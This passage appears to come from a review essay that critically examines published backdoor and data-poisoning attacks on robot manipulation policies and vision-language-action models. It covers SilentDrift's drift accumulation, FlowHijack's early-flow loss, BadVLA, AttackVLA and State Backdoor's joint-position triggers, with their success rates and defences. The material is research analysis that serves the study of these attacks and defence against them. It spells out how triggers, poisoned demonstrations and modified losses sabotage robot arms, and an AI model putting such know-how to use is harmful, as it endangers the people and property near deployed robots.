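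Some differences between the policies are clear without an experiment. A word in the instruction cannot trigger a backdoor in ACT or Diffusion Policy, because neither receives an instruction. The policies also differ in whether an attacker can reach their training data. If someone records 50 demonstrations at home and trains ACT on them, an attacker who can only contribute poisoned data cannot plant a backdoor, however readily ACT would learn one. If the same person fine-tunes SmolVLA on those recordings, the policy also carries whatever it learned from the community datasets it was pretrained on.

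## The view that particular designs add weaknesses of their own

The loss argument explains why a policy learns the behavior in poisoned demonstrations, but not what happens when the policy's output moves an arm. OpenVLA predicts one action and then takes a new image, while SmolVLA on a real robot executes fifty actions before using a new image. Some policies output a target position, and others output a distance to move. SmolVLA and π0 generate their actions in ten small steps, starting from random noise. If any of these design choices lets a small planted error grow, two policies trained on the same poisoned data could differ greatly in how vulnerable they are.

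Two studies from 2026 argue for this view. In *SilentDrift* (January 2026), Xu, Shang and colleagues trace a weakness to the combination of action chunks and delta actions. In *FlowHijack* (April 2026), An, Luo and colleagues trace one to flow matching. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) already list backdoors that exploit action chunking under a separate heading in their long survey, *Vision-Language-Action Safety*.

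### How small offsets add up

With delta actions, the arm's next position is its current position plus the predicted change, *x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + *u*ₜ. Suppose an attacker gets the policy to add a small offset δₜ to each change. After a chunk of *K* actions the arm has moved away from its proper path by

$$x_K^{\text{poisoned}} - x_K^{\text{clean}} = \sum_{i=0}^{K-1} \delta_i$$

If every offset is 1 mm in the same direction and the chunk has 50 actions, the arm ends up 5 cm from where it should be, which is enough to miss a cup. The policy receives no new camera images during those 50 actions, so it can't correct the error.

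With absolute targets, each action instead specifies a position *g*ₜ for the arm to move to. Adding 1 mm to every target puts the arm 1 mm off at both the first step and the fiftieth, because no target depends on the one before it.

The direction of the offsets matters as much as their number. Ordinary prediction errors point in all directions and partly cancel, so fifty independent errors with a typical size of 1 mm add up to about √50 mm, or 7 mm. This is why a slightly inaccurate policy can still pick things up with delta actions. A deliberate drift of 1 mm per step in one direction adds up to 50 mm over the same fifty steps, about seven times as far.

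*Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* proves a more general version. It compares the overall size (the square root of the summed squares) of the errors in the policy's output with that of the resulting position errors. If each delta starts from the previous action, the position errors can be larger by a factor of up to about (2*k* + 1)/π for a chunk of *k* actions, or 32 for a chunk of 50. A steady 1 mm drift gives a factor of 29, which is close to the worst case. The factor is 1 for absolute targets and for offsets measured from the arm's position at the start of the chunk.

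### What SilentDrift found

Xu and colleagues assumed an attacker who can alter only the training data. They changed one demonstration per LIBERO task, about 2% of the data, and only the part in which the gripper approaches the object. In those frames, they added a coloured mark to the images and a gradual sideways drift to the recorded actions. They then fine-tuned two VLAs in the usual way, π0 and the smaller VLA-Adapter, which has 0.5 billion parameters.

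| Policy | Clean success, unpoisoned | Clean success, poisoned | Average ASR | ASR by suite (Spatial / Object / Goal / Long) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 93.2% | 92.4% | 92.7% | 95.4 / 96.9 / 88.2 / 90.1% |
| VLA-Adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 93.2% | 95.6 / 97.1 / 88.7 / 91.4% |

The ASR here is the drop in success relative to the poisoned policy's own clean success rate. Both policies completed about 6 or 7% of their trials when the mark was in view. The results don't include a success rate for an unpoisoned policy shown the same mark. Such a policy would probably have kept working, since the unattacked OpenVLA variants in *BadVLA* did so with that paper's triggers in view.

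This is a strong result for an attacker who touched neither the model nor the training code and left most of each altered demonstration correct. At a poisoning rate of 1%, however, some tasks had no altered demonstrations and the ASR fell sharply, which suggests that the link between mark and drift did not transfer easily from one task to another.

Several follow-up experiments fit the idea that the drift has to build up. An abrupt, constant offset worked about as well as a smooth one, so the total displacement seems to matter more than the shape of the offset. When the mark appeared only in the last few centimetres of the approach, the attack mostly failed because too few steps remained for the drift to accumulate.

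The most direct evidence comes from changing the chunk length. Going from single actions to chunks of four raised the attack success rate substantially, and longer chunks raised it slightly more. Xu and colleagues attribute the levelling-off to the short tasks in LIBERO. A simpler explanation is that once the gripper has missed the object, missing by another few centimetres doesn't change the score.

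The size of the first jump is harder to reconcile with the worked example. At 1 mm per step, a chunk of four allows 4 mm of drift between images, which should not spoil many grasps, so the drift in the experiments must have been much faster. Xu and colleagues give its magnitude as 0.3 metres, six times the 5 cm in their illustration. That also fits poorly with their description of the result as a slight near-miss that people cannot spot on video. They support that description with example frames and a checklist but give no detection rates.

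Chunk length may also affect what the policy learns. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) finds that much of the benefit of chunking comes from training the policy to predict actions from older observations. A policy trained this way may depend less on the latest image and so correct drift less readily. This effect would be separate from that of the time the policy spends acting without a new image.

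### Why single actions do not remove the backdoor

With a chunk length of one, the policy receives a new image before every action, yet the attack success rate was still 56.1%. More than half of the attack's effect therefore remained without its supposed cause, a run of actions executed without a new image.

A little arithmetic shows how this can happen. Suppose the trigger stays in view and adds 1 mm of drift at every step, while the policy notices its position and removes a fraction *c* of the accumulated error each time:

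$$e_{t+1} = (1-c)\,e_t + 1\text{ mm}$$

The error then levels off at 1/*c* millimetres. A policy that corrects 10% of its error per step is never more than 1 cm off. One that corrects only 2% is 3.2 cm off after 50 steps, not much better than the 5 cm it would reach without images. A new image therefore helps only to the extent that the policy can correct its errors, and behaviour cloning teaches this poorly because good demonstrations contain few mistakes to recover from.

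Xu and colleagues allow for this, since they bound the error under single actions by a constant that depends on how well the policy can correct itself. That constant can be large, and their 56.1% result suggests that it often was. This backdoor is possible without chunking, but chunking makes it considerably worse.

The effect of an error also depends on where the arm is. *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking* (2026) criticises theories that use one fixed number for how errors spread through a robot's movements, because the spread can vary with the robot's state and the task's geometry. An error of five centimetres in open air may do no harm, while half a centimetre at the rim of a bowl can determine whether the trial succeeds. Adding up the offsets gives the total displacement, which isn't enough to work out the chance of failure.

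*When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) tried the attack on SmolVLA at the same poisoning rate, and it scored 0%. However, that score covers only the first predicted action, before a slow drift has had time to build up.

### How far this reaches ACT and Diffusion Policy

ACT and Diffusion Policy both use chunks, but they normally predict absolute targets. *Neuro Inspired Robotics* (2026), a review of robot learning, draws the same contrast as the calculation above: with deltas, a slip shifts every later target, whereas with absolute targets the next action corrects it. *Towards Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) agrees and cites the same two policies as examples. On this account the accumulation in *SilentDrift* does not apply to either in its standard form. (Xu and colleagues mention both as chunked policies, but give ACT a chunk of 10 and Diffusion Policy one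 of 100. The published settings are 100 and 16.)

In their developers' descriptions of real-robot use, none of the five policies clearly combines long runs of actions without a new observation with deltas that each build on the last. OpenVLA uses deltas but takes a new image after each action. SmolVLA executes 50 actions at a time, but its test arms take position commands. Accounts of π0 differ: *Neuro Inspired Robotics* describes its actions as absolute joint angles, and *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* as offsets from the start of the chunk. In either format, offsets don't add up within a chunk.

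The attack probably worked so well on π0 because of the benchmark, LIBERO. *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies* cites LIBERO as an example of the convention in which each delta starts from the previous action, and a policy fine-tuned on LIBERO's demonstrations learns to output actions in that form. If so, the weakness comes from the combination of model and dataset, and the same π0 fine-tuned on absolute joint positions would not have this particular weakness.

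The drift also depends on how many actions the policy executes before it receives a new image. At 1 mm per step, π0 would drift 1.6 or 2.5 cm with the original settings of 16 or 25 actions, and the full 5 cm with LeRobot's default of 50.

Absolute targets do not keep a backdoor out. The comparison between 5 cm and 1 mm assumes that the attacker changes every number by the same small amount, but an attacker can change some numbers more than others. A recorded path that bends 5 cm off course is the same path in either format. Each entry differs from the clean one by 1 mm if the path is written as deltas, while the difference grows from 1 mm at the start to 50 mm at the end if it is written as absolute targets. A policy that learns to reproduce the path will follow it in both cases. Zhang and colleagues' robots, which apparently ran ACT and so used absolute targets, still dropped their items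 in 36 of 40 triggered runs.

The action format does affect how the arm recovers once the trigger is out of view. A policy that outputs absolute targets gives the correct position again, while one that outputs deltas has to detect from its inputs that the arm is in the wrong place. The format also affects unintended errors, such as the faint bias that results when a policy has only partially learned a backdoor.

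It may also affect inspection. Xu and colleagues changed the actions but not the arm's position in the images, so the altered deltas in a demonstration add up to a position the arm never reached. A check on single actions could easily miss a discrepancy of 1 mm, but if the check added up the actions over a second or two and compared the total with the arm's recorded movement, the discrepancy would be several centimetres. Nobody seems to have measured whether that stands out from the ordinary lag between commands and movement.

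### Averaging overlapping chunks

ACT's averaging of overlapping predictions might also help, but Xu and colleagues argue in an appendix that it gives no protection. If the averaging weights *w*ᵢ sum to one and the planted drift changes slowly compared with the chunk length, the overlapping predictions all contain nearly the same drift, so

$$\sum_{i=0}^{K-1} w_i\,\delta(t-i) \approx \delta(t)$$

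and the average preserves it. Random errors, by contrast, shrink by a factor of √*K* when the weights are equal. Averaging would thus remove the harmless noise and leave the attack intact.

The algebra is right, but its condition probably doesn't hold for most of the attack. ACT's chunks cover 100 actions, or two seconds, and the attack acts only during the final approach to an object, which is unlikely to last much longer than that and may well be shorter. Predictions made before the trigger appeared contain no drift. With equal weights, half a second after the trigger comes into view, only about 25 of the 100 overlapping predictions would contain the drift, so the average would carry roughly a quarter of the drift in the newest prediction. After two seconds it would carry all of it. Averaging therefore delays the backdoor, and a delay could matter because the attack failed when it started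 too late in the approach.

Applying the argument to ACT raises a more basic problem. A policy that averages in this way must make a new prediction from a new image at each step, so it never goes through the stretch of acting without new images on which the rest of *SilentDrift* depends. The appendix shows that a slow drift can pass through a filter, but not that it accumulates unseen. The experiments included neither averaging nor ACT.

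### What a defence would cost

Taking a new image before every action reduced the attack success rate to 56.1%, but Xu and colleagues consider this impractical for large models because each prediction takes too long. It would also lose much of the benefit of chunking, which reduces the build-up of errors in ordinary use, as *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* confirms. ACT barely worked without chunking.

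Xu and colleagues instead propose a separate monitor that would watch the scene and cut a chunk short only when the gripper nears an object. They have not built it, and they expect the threshold to be hard to set, because a strict monitor would keep interrupting normal movements and a lenient one would miss a gentle drift.

Changing how the dataset records its actions seems to sacrifice less performance. In the real-robot trials of *Demystifying Action Space Design for Robotic Manipulation Policies*, offsets from the start of the chunk beat step-by-step deltas on all three tasks tested, by 10 percentage points or more on average. They also beat absolute targets, both for a policy modelled on ACT and for one that uses flow matching. *Flex-π* (2026), a recent robot model, measures every action in a chunk from the starting pose to keep errors from accumulating. This change removes the fifty-fold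 multiplication without reducing ordinary performance, although the policy can still learn a drift that someone has written into the demonstrations in full.

### FlowHijack and the early part of the flow

*FlowHijack* targets the velocity field that π0 uses to turn random noise (τ = 0) into a chunk of actions (τ = 1). An and colleagues plant their backdoor in the first part of this process.

Their attacker is a training-control attacker, who fine-tunes a public copy of π0 with a modified loss and then releases it as an improved version. On clean images the ordinary flow-matching loss applies. On images with the trigger, the attacker adds

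$$\big\lVert v_\theta(A^\tau, \tilde o) - (A^\ast - \varepsilon)\big\rVert^2, \qquad 0 \le \tau \le \tau_0,$$

where õ is the observation with the trigger, *A*\* is the chunk the attacker wants, and *A*^τ lies on the straight line from the noise ε to *A*\*. It is the usual loss with the attacker's actions in place of the recorded ones, restricted to the early part of the flow. In the main experiments τ₀ was 0.4, which covers the first four of π0's ten steps. A further term keeps the speed of the malicious movement close to normal.

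An and colleagues tried two kinds of *A*\*. With "pose-locking", the robot moves to a fixed pose. With "initial perturbation", it makes the right movement but with a constant offset, so it misses the object. They altered 10% of the demonstrations, or five per task, and used three kinds of trigger: a white patch in the image, the state of an object (such as a cup turned upside down), and something in the background (such as a potted plant).

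They also adapted *BadVLA* to π0 for comparison. *BadVLA* separates the features of triggered images from those of clean images. The attack success rates on LIBERO were as follows.

| Trigger | Attack | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White patch | Adapted *BadVLA* | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |
| | *FlowHijack*, fixed pose | 88.9% | 100% | 96.7% | 100% |
| | *FlowHijack*, offset | 91.1% | 95.5% | 93.1% | 86.7% |
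| Object state | Adapted *BadVLA* | 13.4% | 68.9% | 11.2% | 62.2% |
| | *FlowHijack*, fixed pose | 73.3% | 71.1% | 100% | 57.8% |
| | *FlowHijack*, offset | 91.1% | 73.1% | 100% | 64.4% |
| Background | Adapted *BadVLA* | 15.3% | 71.1% | 11.7% | 67.1% |
| | *FlowHijack*, fixed pose | 100% | 68.9% | 97.8% | 88.9% |
| | *FlowHijack*, offset | 100% | 66.7% | 100% | 88.9% |

Without the trigger, the backdoored policies' success rates stayed within about six percentage points of the original policy's on every suite, and were usually much closer. The upside-down cup triggered the backdoor at different sizes and positions, but the same cup standing upright or lying on its side led to failure only about 10% of the time. So the policy had learned to respond to the cup's orientation rather than just its presence.

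An and colleagues define attack success rate (ASR) as the raw failure rate with the trigger present, so a high ASR does not establish that a pose-locked robot reached the intended pose. On the Long suite, the offset attack's ASR was 64.4%. The policy completed 82.8% of trials without the object-state trigger and 35.6% with it, a relative drop of 57%. The paper also applies its definition inconsistently. It reports an ASR of zero on the Long suite for a policy trained without the backdoor term in the loss, which would mean that the policy never failed with the trigger present, yet the same policy failed 15.6% of its clean trials.

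Many of the rates are multiples of 1/45, which suggests that each suite had 45 triggered trials. The standard error would then be around seven percentage points for rates near 50%, so small differences in the table, such as 68.9% against 71.1%, are not meaningful.

An and colleagues also fine-tuned π0 for ten tasks on a real Franka arm, five at a desk and five in a kitchen. In one task, a white bag in the background made the arm stop short of an ink bottle. They say the backdoored policies failed consistently when the trigger was present, but give no rates.

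### The comparison with BadVLA

A central claim of *FlowHijack* is that backdoors designed for token-based models such as OpenVLA "cannot be directly applied" to flow-matching models. The paper's own table weakens that claim, because an adapted *BadVLA* with a white-patch trigger reached 95 to 100% attack success on π0, matching or exceeding *FlowHijack* on three of the four suites.

This should not be very surprising, because *BadVLA* corrupts the image features before they reach the action head and does not rely on tokens. A flow-matching head is no better protected against corrupted features than one that emits tokens.

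The attack did depend heavily on the trigger. With the cup or the background object, its ASR fell to between 11% and 15% on the Goal and Spatial suites. The policy failed about 6% of its clean trials on Goal, so an ASR of 11.2% means that the cup had almost no effect. An and colleagues suggest that a pretrained vision-language model treats an upright and an upside-down cup as nearly the same thing and is hard to train to distinguish them. That is plausible for Goal and Spatial, but it does not explain why the same two kinds of trigger reached 62 to 71% on the Object and Long suites. On those two suites, *FlowHijack* clearly outperformed this attack only with the background trigger on Long, at 88.9% against 67.1%.

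The baseline may also have been weaker than necessary, and a better adaptation might have narrowed the gap. The adapted version kept the original's training settings, which were chosen for a different model. It also dropped the term that holds clean features in place, and in *BadVLA*'s own tests, removing that term noticeably hurt clean performance. The adapted attack cut clean success on the Long suite from 85.2% to between 69.6% and 74.7%.

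The evidence supports a narrower finding that, on some suites, training the action head directly made subtle triggers work where separating image features did not. Defenders therefore cannot count on a trigger being conspicuous. But this result is about cues and training objectives, and it does not show that flow-matching models are fundamentally different from other policies.

### Does the flow amplify early errors?

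An and colleagues argue that their attack on flow matching works because the solver (the procedure that adds up the steps) amplifies a small error at the start over the rest of the path, so corrupting the early field is enough. If that were so, every flow-matching policy would have a built-in weakness that ACT and OpenVLA lack.

A one-dimensional example shows what the claim requires. Suppose the correct action is 0.8, the attacker's action is 0, and the starting noise is −0.4. On the clean path, the velocity is 1.2, so the value after four of the ten steps is 0.08. If the attack directs the first four steps toward 0 instead, the velocity is 0.4 and the value after them is −0.24, an error of 0.32.

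Suppose the rest of the field is ideal and aims at the correct action. From a point *x* at time τ, the distance left is 0.8 − *x* and the time left is 1 − τ, so the velocity is

$$v(x,\tau) = \frac{0.8 - x}{1 - \tau}$$

At τ = 0.4 this gives 1.04 / 0.6, or about 1.73. Six steps at that speed cover 1.04 and arrive at exactly 0.8, so the error is gone. An ideal later field fully corrects an early error of any size.

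If the field gave the clean velocity of 1.2 in the six remaining steps, the result would be 0.48 and the error would stay at 0.32. The error grows only if those steps also lead away from the correct action. If they continue towards the attacker's value, the result is 0 and the error rises to 0.8. The extra error comes from the six additional bad steps rather than from amplification by the solver, which only adds up the steps the field gives it.

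The attack therefore depends on the later field not steering back to the correct action, which the training objective allows. The ordinary loss covers clean images. The attack's loss covers triggered images only up to τ₀, and the speed term constrains how fast the value moves but not its direction. Nothing in the objective trains the network to return to the correct action when the trigger is in view and τ is above τ₀. One network produces the whole field, with τ as an input, so what it learns about the trigger at τ = 0.4 probably carries over to 0.5 and beyond. An and colleagues describe the later field as largely unperturbed, but their loss supports this only for clean images.

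An and colleagues' own test of the window fits this reading. With the offset attack on the Goal suite, altering only the first tenth of the flow gave an ASR of 23.9%, altering the first fifth gave 57.4%, and altering 40% or more gave 100%. If the solver strongly amplified early errors, altering the first tenth should have had a large effect, because those errors have the most path left in which to grow. They attribute the low figures to too little training signal for the network to learn the malicious field. That may be part of the reason, but the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

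*DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026), a study of a different kind of attack, offers some independent evidence. Tae and Lee placed a computed adversarial patch in the view of an unmodified π0. In one experiment, they included the patch during a single early step of the flow and used the clean image for all other steps. The deviation from the clean velocity first shrank and then grew about threefold. So the velocity field of a real π0 at later steps does not behave like the ideal one, even with clean images.

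That partly supports An and colleagues. But the measurement is of velocity, which also differs from the clean velocity when the field is correcting an error. In the example above, the ideal field moves at 1.73 where the clean path moves at 1.2, and this difference persists while the error in the action falls to zero. Settling the question would require measuring how far the finished action ends up from the clean one.

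In Tae and Lee's main result, a patch computed to disrupt only the first step made π0 fail nearly all the tasks it could otherwise do. But the patch stayed in view during all ten steps, so this result doesn't isolate the effect of the early error either.

### What clean fine-tuning and filtering left of the backdoor

An and colleagues tested whether further training on clean demonstrations, which a customer might do to adapt a downloaded model, would remove the backdoor. They used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights, on two suites. The starting figures match those for the fixed-pose attack with the object-state trigger.

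| Fine-tuning steps | ASR, Goal | ASR, Spatial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 73.3% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 72.8% |
| 3,000 | 86.7% | 64.7% |
| 5,000 | 69.8% | 58.2% |
| 10,000 | 67.7% | 55.6% |

After 10,000 training steps, the backdoor had lost about a third of its strength on Goal and a quarter on Spatial. Most of the decline came in the first 5,000 steps, and the next 5,000 removed only another two or three percentage points. Clean success was at least as high as before, so a user who watched only the robot's normal work would have seen no sign of the remaining backdoor. The test did not include fine-tuning all the weights, which could have a larger effect.

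A filter that rejects movements ending more than 10 cm from the task's target cut the ASR of the fixed-pose version of the attack on Goal from 100% to 17.8%. The offset version still had an ASR of 82.2%, because an arm that just misses an object finishes close to where it should. The filter also needs the target's location, which a robot working from camera images usually doesn't have.

### Who could exploit the flow

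SmolVLA generates actions the same way π0 does, so an attacker could in principle apply the same modified loss to its action expert. An and colleagues tested only π0 and left Diffusion Policy, which uses a related denoising process, to future work. ACT generates each chunk of actions in a single pass and OpenVLA outputs tokens, so neither has a velocity field to alter.

Someone who can only upload demonstrations cannot confine a backdoor to the early part of the flow, because the victim's ordinary loss covers all of it. But the attack may not need that restriction. In *FlowHijack*, it also scored 100% when it covered the first 80% of the flow, which is close to what ordinary training on poisoned demonstrations would do, and clean success was only about one percentage point lower than with the 40% window. *SilentDrift* had already put a backdoor into π0 using altered data and an unmodified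 loss. An and colleagues did not try that simpler attack with their own triggers, so it is unclear how much their changes to the loss contributed.

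## Do attacks carry over from one model to another?

If the weakness lies in behaviour cloning itself, an attack that works on one policy should work on the others. *SilentDrift* and *FlowHijack* don't show whether this is true, because neither tested its attack on ACT, Diffusion Policy or OpenVLA. Other studies have tested one attack on several models and concluded that it "transfers", which can mean three different things.

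Saying that an attack carries over can mean three things. The first is that an attacker can repeat the whole method on a new model and train the backdoor into it afresh. The second is that a trigger found with one model also works on a victim who trains a different one. This matters to a data-only attacker, who may not know which model the victim will use. It is only in question when the trigger was computed or searched for, because an ordinary object such as a mug doesn't depend on the model. The third is that other researchers tried the attack and got the same result.

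### Repeating a method on another model

*BadVLA*, an attack that trains the model to separate the image features of triggered and clean scenes, has the best record. *AttackVLA* reran it on OpenVLA, SpatialVLA and π0-FAST, a version of π0 that outputs actions as tokens. With a pixel patch in view, the three models failed 100%, 99.5% and 98.8% of LIBERO trials. With a red mug as the trigger, they failed 98 to 99%. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) also trained *BadVLA* into OpenVLA, to test a defence. In 500 trials per suite, the backdoored policies completed 94 to 99% of clean trials and none of the triggered ones. An and colleagues adapted *BadVLA* to π0, where it also worked when the trigger was a white patch.

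These are raw failure rates, so they include failures that weak models would have without the trigger, as *AttackVLA* also warns. On the Long suite, SpatialVLA policies carrying a different backdoor completed only 14 to 23% of their clean trials, so a failure rate of about 80% would be expected even without a trigger.

A targeted attack avoids this problem. *AttackVLA* introduced one called BackdoorVLA, in which the attacker replaces 4% of the demonstrations with ones that pair a trigger object and a trigger word with a different task. The attack succeeds only if the robot carries out that task. The average ASR on LIBERO was 75% for OpenVLA, 52% for SpatialVLA and 48% for π0-FAST.

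OpenVLA has by far the highest attack success rate (ASR), but the planted task comes from the same benchmark as the ordinary tasks, so a policy that is poor at those will also be poor at the attacker's. Clean success rates were 88% for OpenVLA, 61% for SpatialVLA and 76% for π0-FAST. Dividing each policy's ASR by its clean success rate gives 0.86 for OpenVLA, 0.85 for SpatialVLA and 0.64 for π0-FAST, so SpatialVLA's low ASR seems to reflect a weak model more than a resistant one. π0-FAST's lower ratio comes partly from the Goal suite, where the attack worked in only 10% of trials.

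Adversarial attacks, which don't alter training, transferred much less well. One computed patch caused OpenVLA to fail in every trial, SpatialVLA in 55% and π0-FAST in 25%. An attack that adds computed text to the instruction froze OpenVLA in 79% of trials, SpatialVLA in 7% and π0-FAST in none. The loss argument helps explain the difference, because a backdoor attacker can train the same flaw into each new model.

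The move from simulation to a real arm can cost an attack more than a change of model. TabVLA, an earlier version of an attack now called DropVLA, tries to make the gripper open when the trigger appears. With a visual trigger it succeeded in 94% of simulated trials on π0-FAST, but in only 20% on a physical Franka arm. BackdoorVLA held up better, with 50% on the arm, where the policy's clean success rate was 60%. (TabVLA's four authors all worked on *AttackVLA* too, so its results for that attack are not an outside check.)

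### The arm's starting position as a trigger

*State Backdoor* (January 2026) is the widest test across architectures, covering ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA, π0 and OpenVLA. Its trigger is the position of the arm's joints when a task begins. This requires no unusual object on the table, and changes in lighting or camera angle don't alter the joint readings.

The attacker alters demonstrations that the victim will use for fine-tuning, without knowing which model the victim has. Later, someone must put the arm in the trigger position. *State Backdoor* suggests a maintenance technician, whose job includes resetting joints and calibrating the arm. A fault that appears only from one starting position would be harder to trace than simpler sabotage by a technician.

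The attacker chooses the position using a surrogate, a model that stands in for the victim's. A search procedure proposes small shifts from the normal starting position and scores each one. A shift scores well if the surrogate learns to fail from the shifted position but still behaves normally from the usual one, and if the shift is too small to look odd.

The poisoned demonstrations reverse the sign of every recorded action. *State Backdoor* compared this with random actions on SmolVLA. Random actions gave an average ASR of 71% and reduced clean success to 75%, while reversed actions gave an average ASR of about 90% and clean success of about 91%. This difference is expected from the loss argument, and it fits *BadVLA*'s failed trial of data poisoning with random actions.

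Reversing an action's sign has a different effect in each action format. A delta action of +5 degrees becomes −5, so the joint moves the other way. An absolute target of 45 degrees becomes −45, which sends the joint to a mirror-image position. *State Backdoor* describes its actions as displacements or velocities, but ACT normally predicts absolute targets, and the paper doesn't discuss the difference. The trigger may be subtle, but in either format, anyone who compared the recorded actions in the altered demonstrations with the video would see that they disagree.

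### Results on a real arm and in simulation

The experiments used an SO-101 arm and five tasks: picking up a block and placing it in a bin, opening a drawer, pressing a button, inserting a peg and pushing a tennis ball. The attacker altered ten of the 100 demonstrations for each task. The attack is untargeted, and its ASR is the share of triggered trials in which the attack makes the task fail.

For comparison, *State Backdoor* also ran *BadVLA* and an attack from *TrojanRobot* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024). The table gives averages over the five real tasks and over the four LIBERO suites.

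| Policy | Clean success on the real arm, unpoisoned / *State Backdoor* | *State Backdoor* ASR, real arm / LIBERO | *BadVLA* ASR, real arm / LIBERO | *TrojanRobot* ASR, real arm / LIBERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 82.6 / 81.3% | 95.7 / 75.0% | 63.9 / 75.7% | 51.7 / 74.5% |
| Diffusion Policy | 88.1 / 87.3% | 92.3 / 75.6% | 69.5 / 76.3% | 60.6 / 69.8% |
| SmolVLA | 91.3 / 88.8% | 90.8 / 85.6% | 64.9 / 85.1% | 49.4 / 81.5% |
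| π0 | 98.3 / 96.1% | 95.2 / 86.1% | 72.1 / 85.9% | 66.3 / 85.8% |
| OpenVLA | 92.7 / 91.8% | 94.2 / 88.5% | 66.9 / 85.4% | 54.2 / 85.0% |

On the real arm, the starting-position trigger had an attack success rate between 89.5% and 98.3% for every combination of model and task, and it lowered clean success by at most a few points. The five models differ in size, inputs, pretraining and action head, yet their average attack success rates lie within five points of one another. Taken at face value, these results strongly support the idea that the models share a weakness.

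On LIBERO, the starting-position attack loses almost all of its advantage over the other attacks. Across all models and suites, ASR averaged 82% for the starting-position attack, 82% for *BadVLA* and 79% for the third attack. *State Backdoor* attributes its lead on the real arm to visual triggers being unstable under real lighting and viewpoints. That would explain why *BadVLA* does better in simulation than on the arm, but not why the starting-position attack does worse there, even with the Long suite left out. Joint positions in a simulator are perfectly reliable, so its trigger should work at least as well.

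The comparison in *State Backdoor* may also make its own attack look too strong relative to *BadVLA*. In its tests on OpenVLA in LIBERO, *BadVLA* reached only 81 to 89%, while *AttackVLA* reported 96 to 100% and Fu and colleagues reported 100% on the same four suites. *State Backdoor* therefore probably tested a weaker version of *BadVLA* than the original, and its real-arm results for *BadVLA* may also be too low.

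The other baseline is poorly suited to these policies. Wang and colleagues designed their attack for robots made of separate modules, in which a language model plans the steps, a vision model finds the objects and fixed routines move the arm. The attacker adds another model that interferes with the messages between the planner and the vision model. When a CD is in view, for example, a robot told to put the rubbish in the bin tries to put the bin in the rubbish. The attack needs no access to the policy's training data. ACT has no planner and receives no text, so it has no such messages. *State Backdoor* still reports a success rate for this attack on ACT, but doesn't explain how the attack was adapted.

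The attack again worked well when ACT and Diffusion Policy were trained from random weights on three of the tasks. This extends the main result only modestly, because people normally train both models almost entirely from scratch.

### Would an unpoisoned policy fail from the same position?

*State Backdoor* gives no results for an unpoisoned policy that starts from the trigger position. This is a serious gap, because many robot policies fail when the arm starts from an unfamiliar position.

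*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten unpoisoned VLAs in LIBERO after changing the arm's starting joint angles. π0's success rate fell from 94.2% to 6.6%, and OpenVLA's from 76.5% to 4.1%. The least affected model completed 50.3% of its trials. Without any backdoor, π0 and OpenVLA therefore failed 93% and 96% of the time from unfamiliar starting positions, close to the 95% and 94% that *State Backdoor* reports for its attack on the real arm.

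The resemblance may be a coincidence. Fei and colleagues changed the joints by 0.1 to 0.5, presumably in radians (about 6 to 29 degrees). The search in *State Backdoor* favours small shifts, but the paper doesn't report the size of the shifts it used, so it is unclear whether an ordinary policy would still work under them. A policy trained on varied starting positions might also tolerate a shift that makes one trained on LIBERO fail.

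The question still matters for newer models. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success under changed starting positions for its own model, 6.5 points above the best competitor. But in *RoboSeed* (2026), another recent model completed 96.8% of standard LIBERO trials and only 60.8% when the starting position changed.

Something other than confusion does seem to contribute to the failures in *State Backdoor*. On SmolVLA, switching between random and reversed actions in the poisoned demonstrations changed the ASR by about 20 points. If the starting position alone caused the failures, the planted actions should have made little difference. The missing control would show how much of the remaining 71% comes from the backdoor and how much from the arm starting in the wrong place.

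### Two results that are hard to explain

On LIBERO's Long suite, the poisoned ACT policy completed 48.3% of its trials without the trigger and failed the other 51.7%, while its reported attack success rate (ASR) is 45.7%. If ASR is the share of triggered trials that failed, the robot did better with the trigger than without it. Diffusion Policy shows the same pattern, with 53.9% failures on clean trials and an ASR of 43.2%. The gap is wider under the modular-robot attack, where Diffusion Policy failed 57.8% of clean trials but had an ASR of 24.5%. On the same reading, the trigger would have raised its success rate from 42% to 76%.

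The numbers would be possible if ASR meant the relative drop in success. ACT's 45.7% would then mean that the trigger cut its success rate from 48.3% to about 26%. But *State Backdoor* defines ASR as the proportion of triggered episodes in which the attack causes failure, and doesn't mention adjusting for the success rate without the trigger. Perhaps the experimenters tried to count only failures they could attribute to the trigger. The choice of definition matters much less on the real arm, where the policies rarely failed without the trigger.

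The model that *OpenVLA* describes has no joint-position input, so it could recognise the trigger only from the camera image.

That could work if somebody recorded the poisoned demonstrations with the arm in the trigger position. However, *State Backdoor* suggests that this isn't how they were made, because it describes the attacker taking existing samples, inserting the trigger state and changing the actions. If the images stayed as they were, OpenVLA was trained on the same kind of scene with normal actions in 90% of the demonstrations and reversed actions in 10%. Nothing in its input would distinguish the two groups, so it could not learn to respond to the starting position. Yet the paper reports an average ASR of 94%.

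One explanation is that the experimenters added a joint-position input to OpenVLA, which some later versions have. The paper's general description of a VLA includes a component that reads the robot's state, but the paper mentions no change to OpenVLA. Another is that OpenVLA failed for reasons unrelated to the backdoor, as it often did in Fei and colleagues' tests. Until someone confirms which inputs OpenVLA received, its results are weak evidence that this trigger works on all five architectures.

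### Triggers found with one model and used on another

An attacker who controls only the training data must do any search for a trigger without the victim's model. *State Backdoor* tests this by using each of the five models as a surrogate to find starting positions that serve as triggers, then poisoning ACT, Diffusion Policy and OpenVLA with them.

| Surrogate used to find the trigger | ASR on ACT | ASR on Diffusion Policy | ASR on OpenVLA |
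|---|---|---|---|
| ACT | 90.1% | 89.8% | 89.9% |
| Diffusion Policy | 89.4% | 90.0% | 89.5% |
| SmolVLA | 89.7% | 89.2% | 89.1% |
| π0 | 90.3% | 89.5% | 90.0% |
| OpenVLA | 89.8% | 89.7% | 90.2% |

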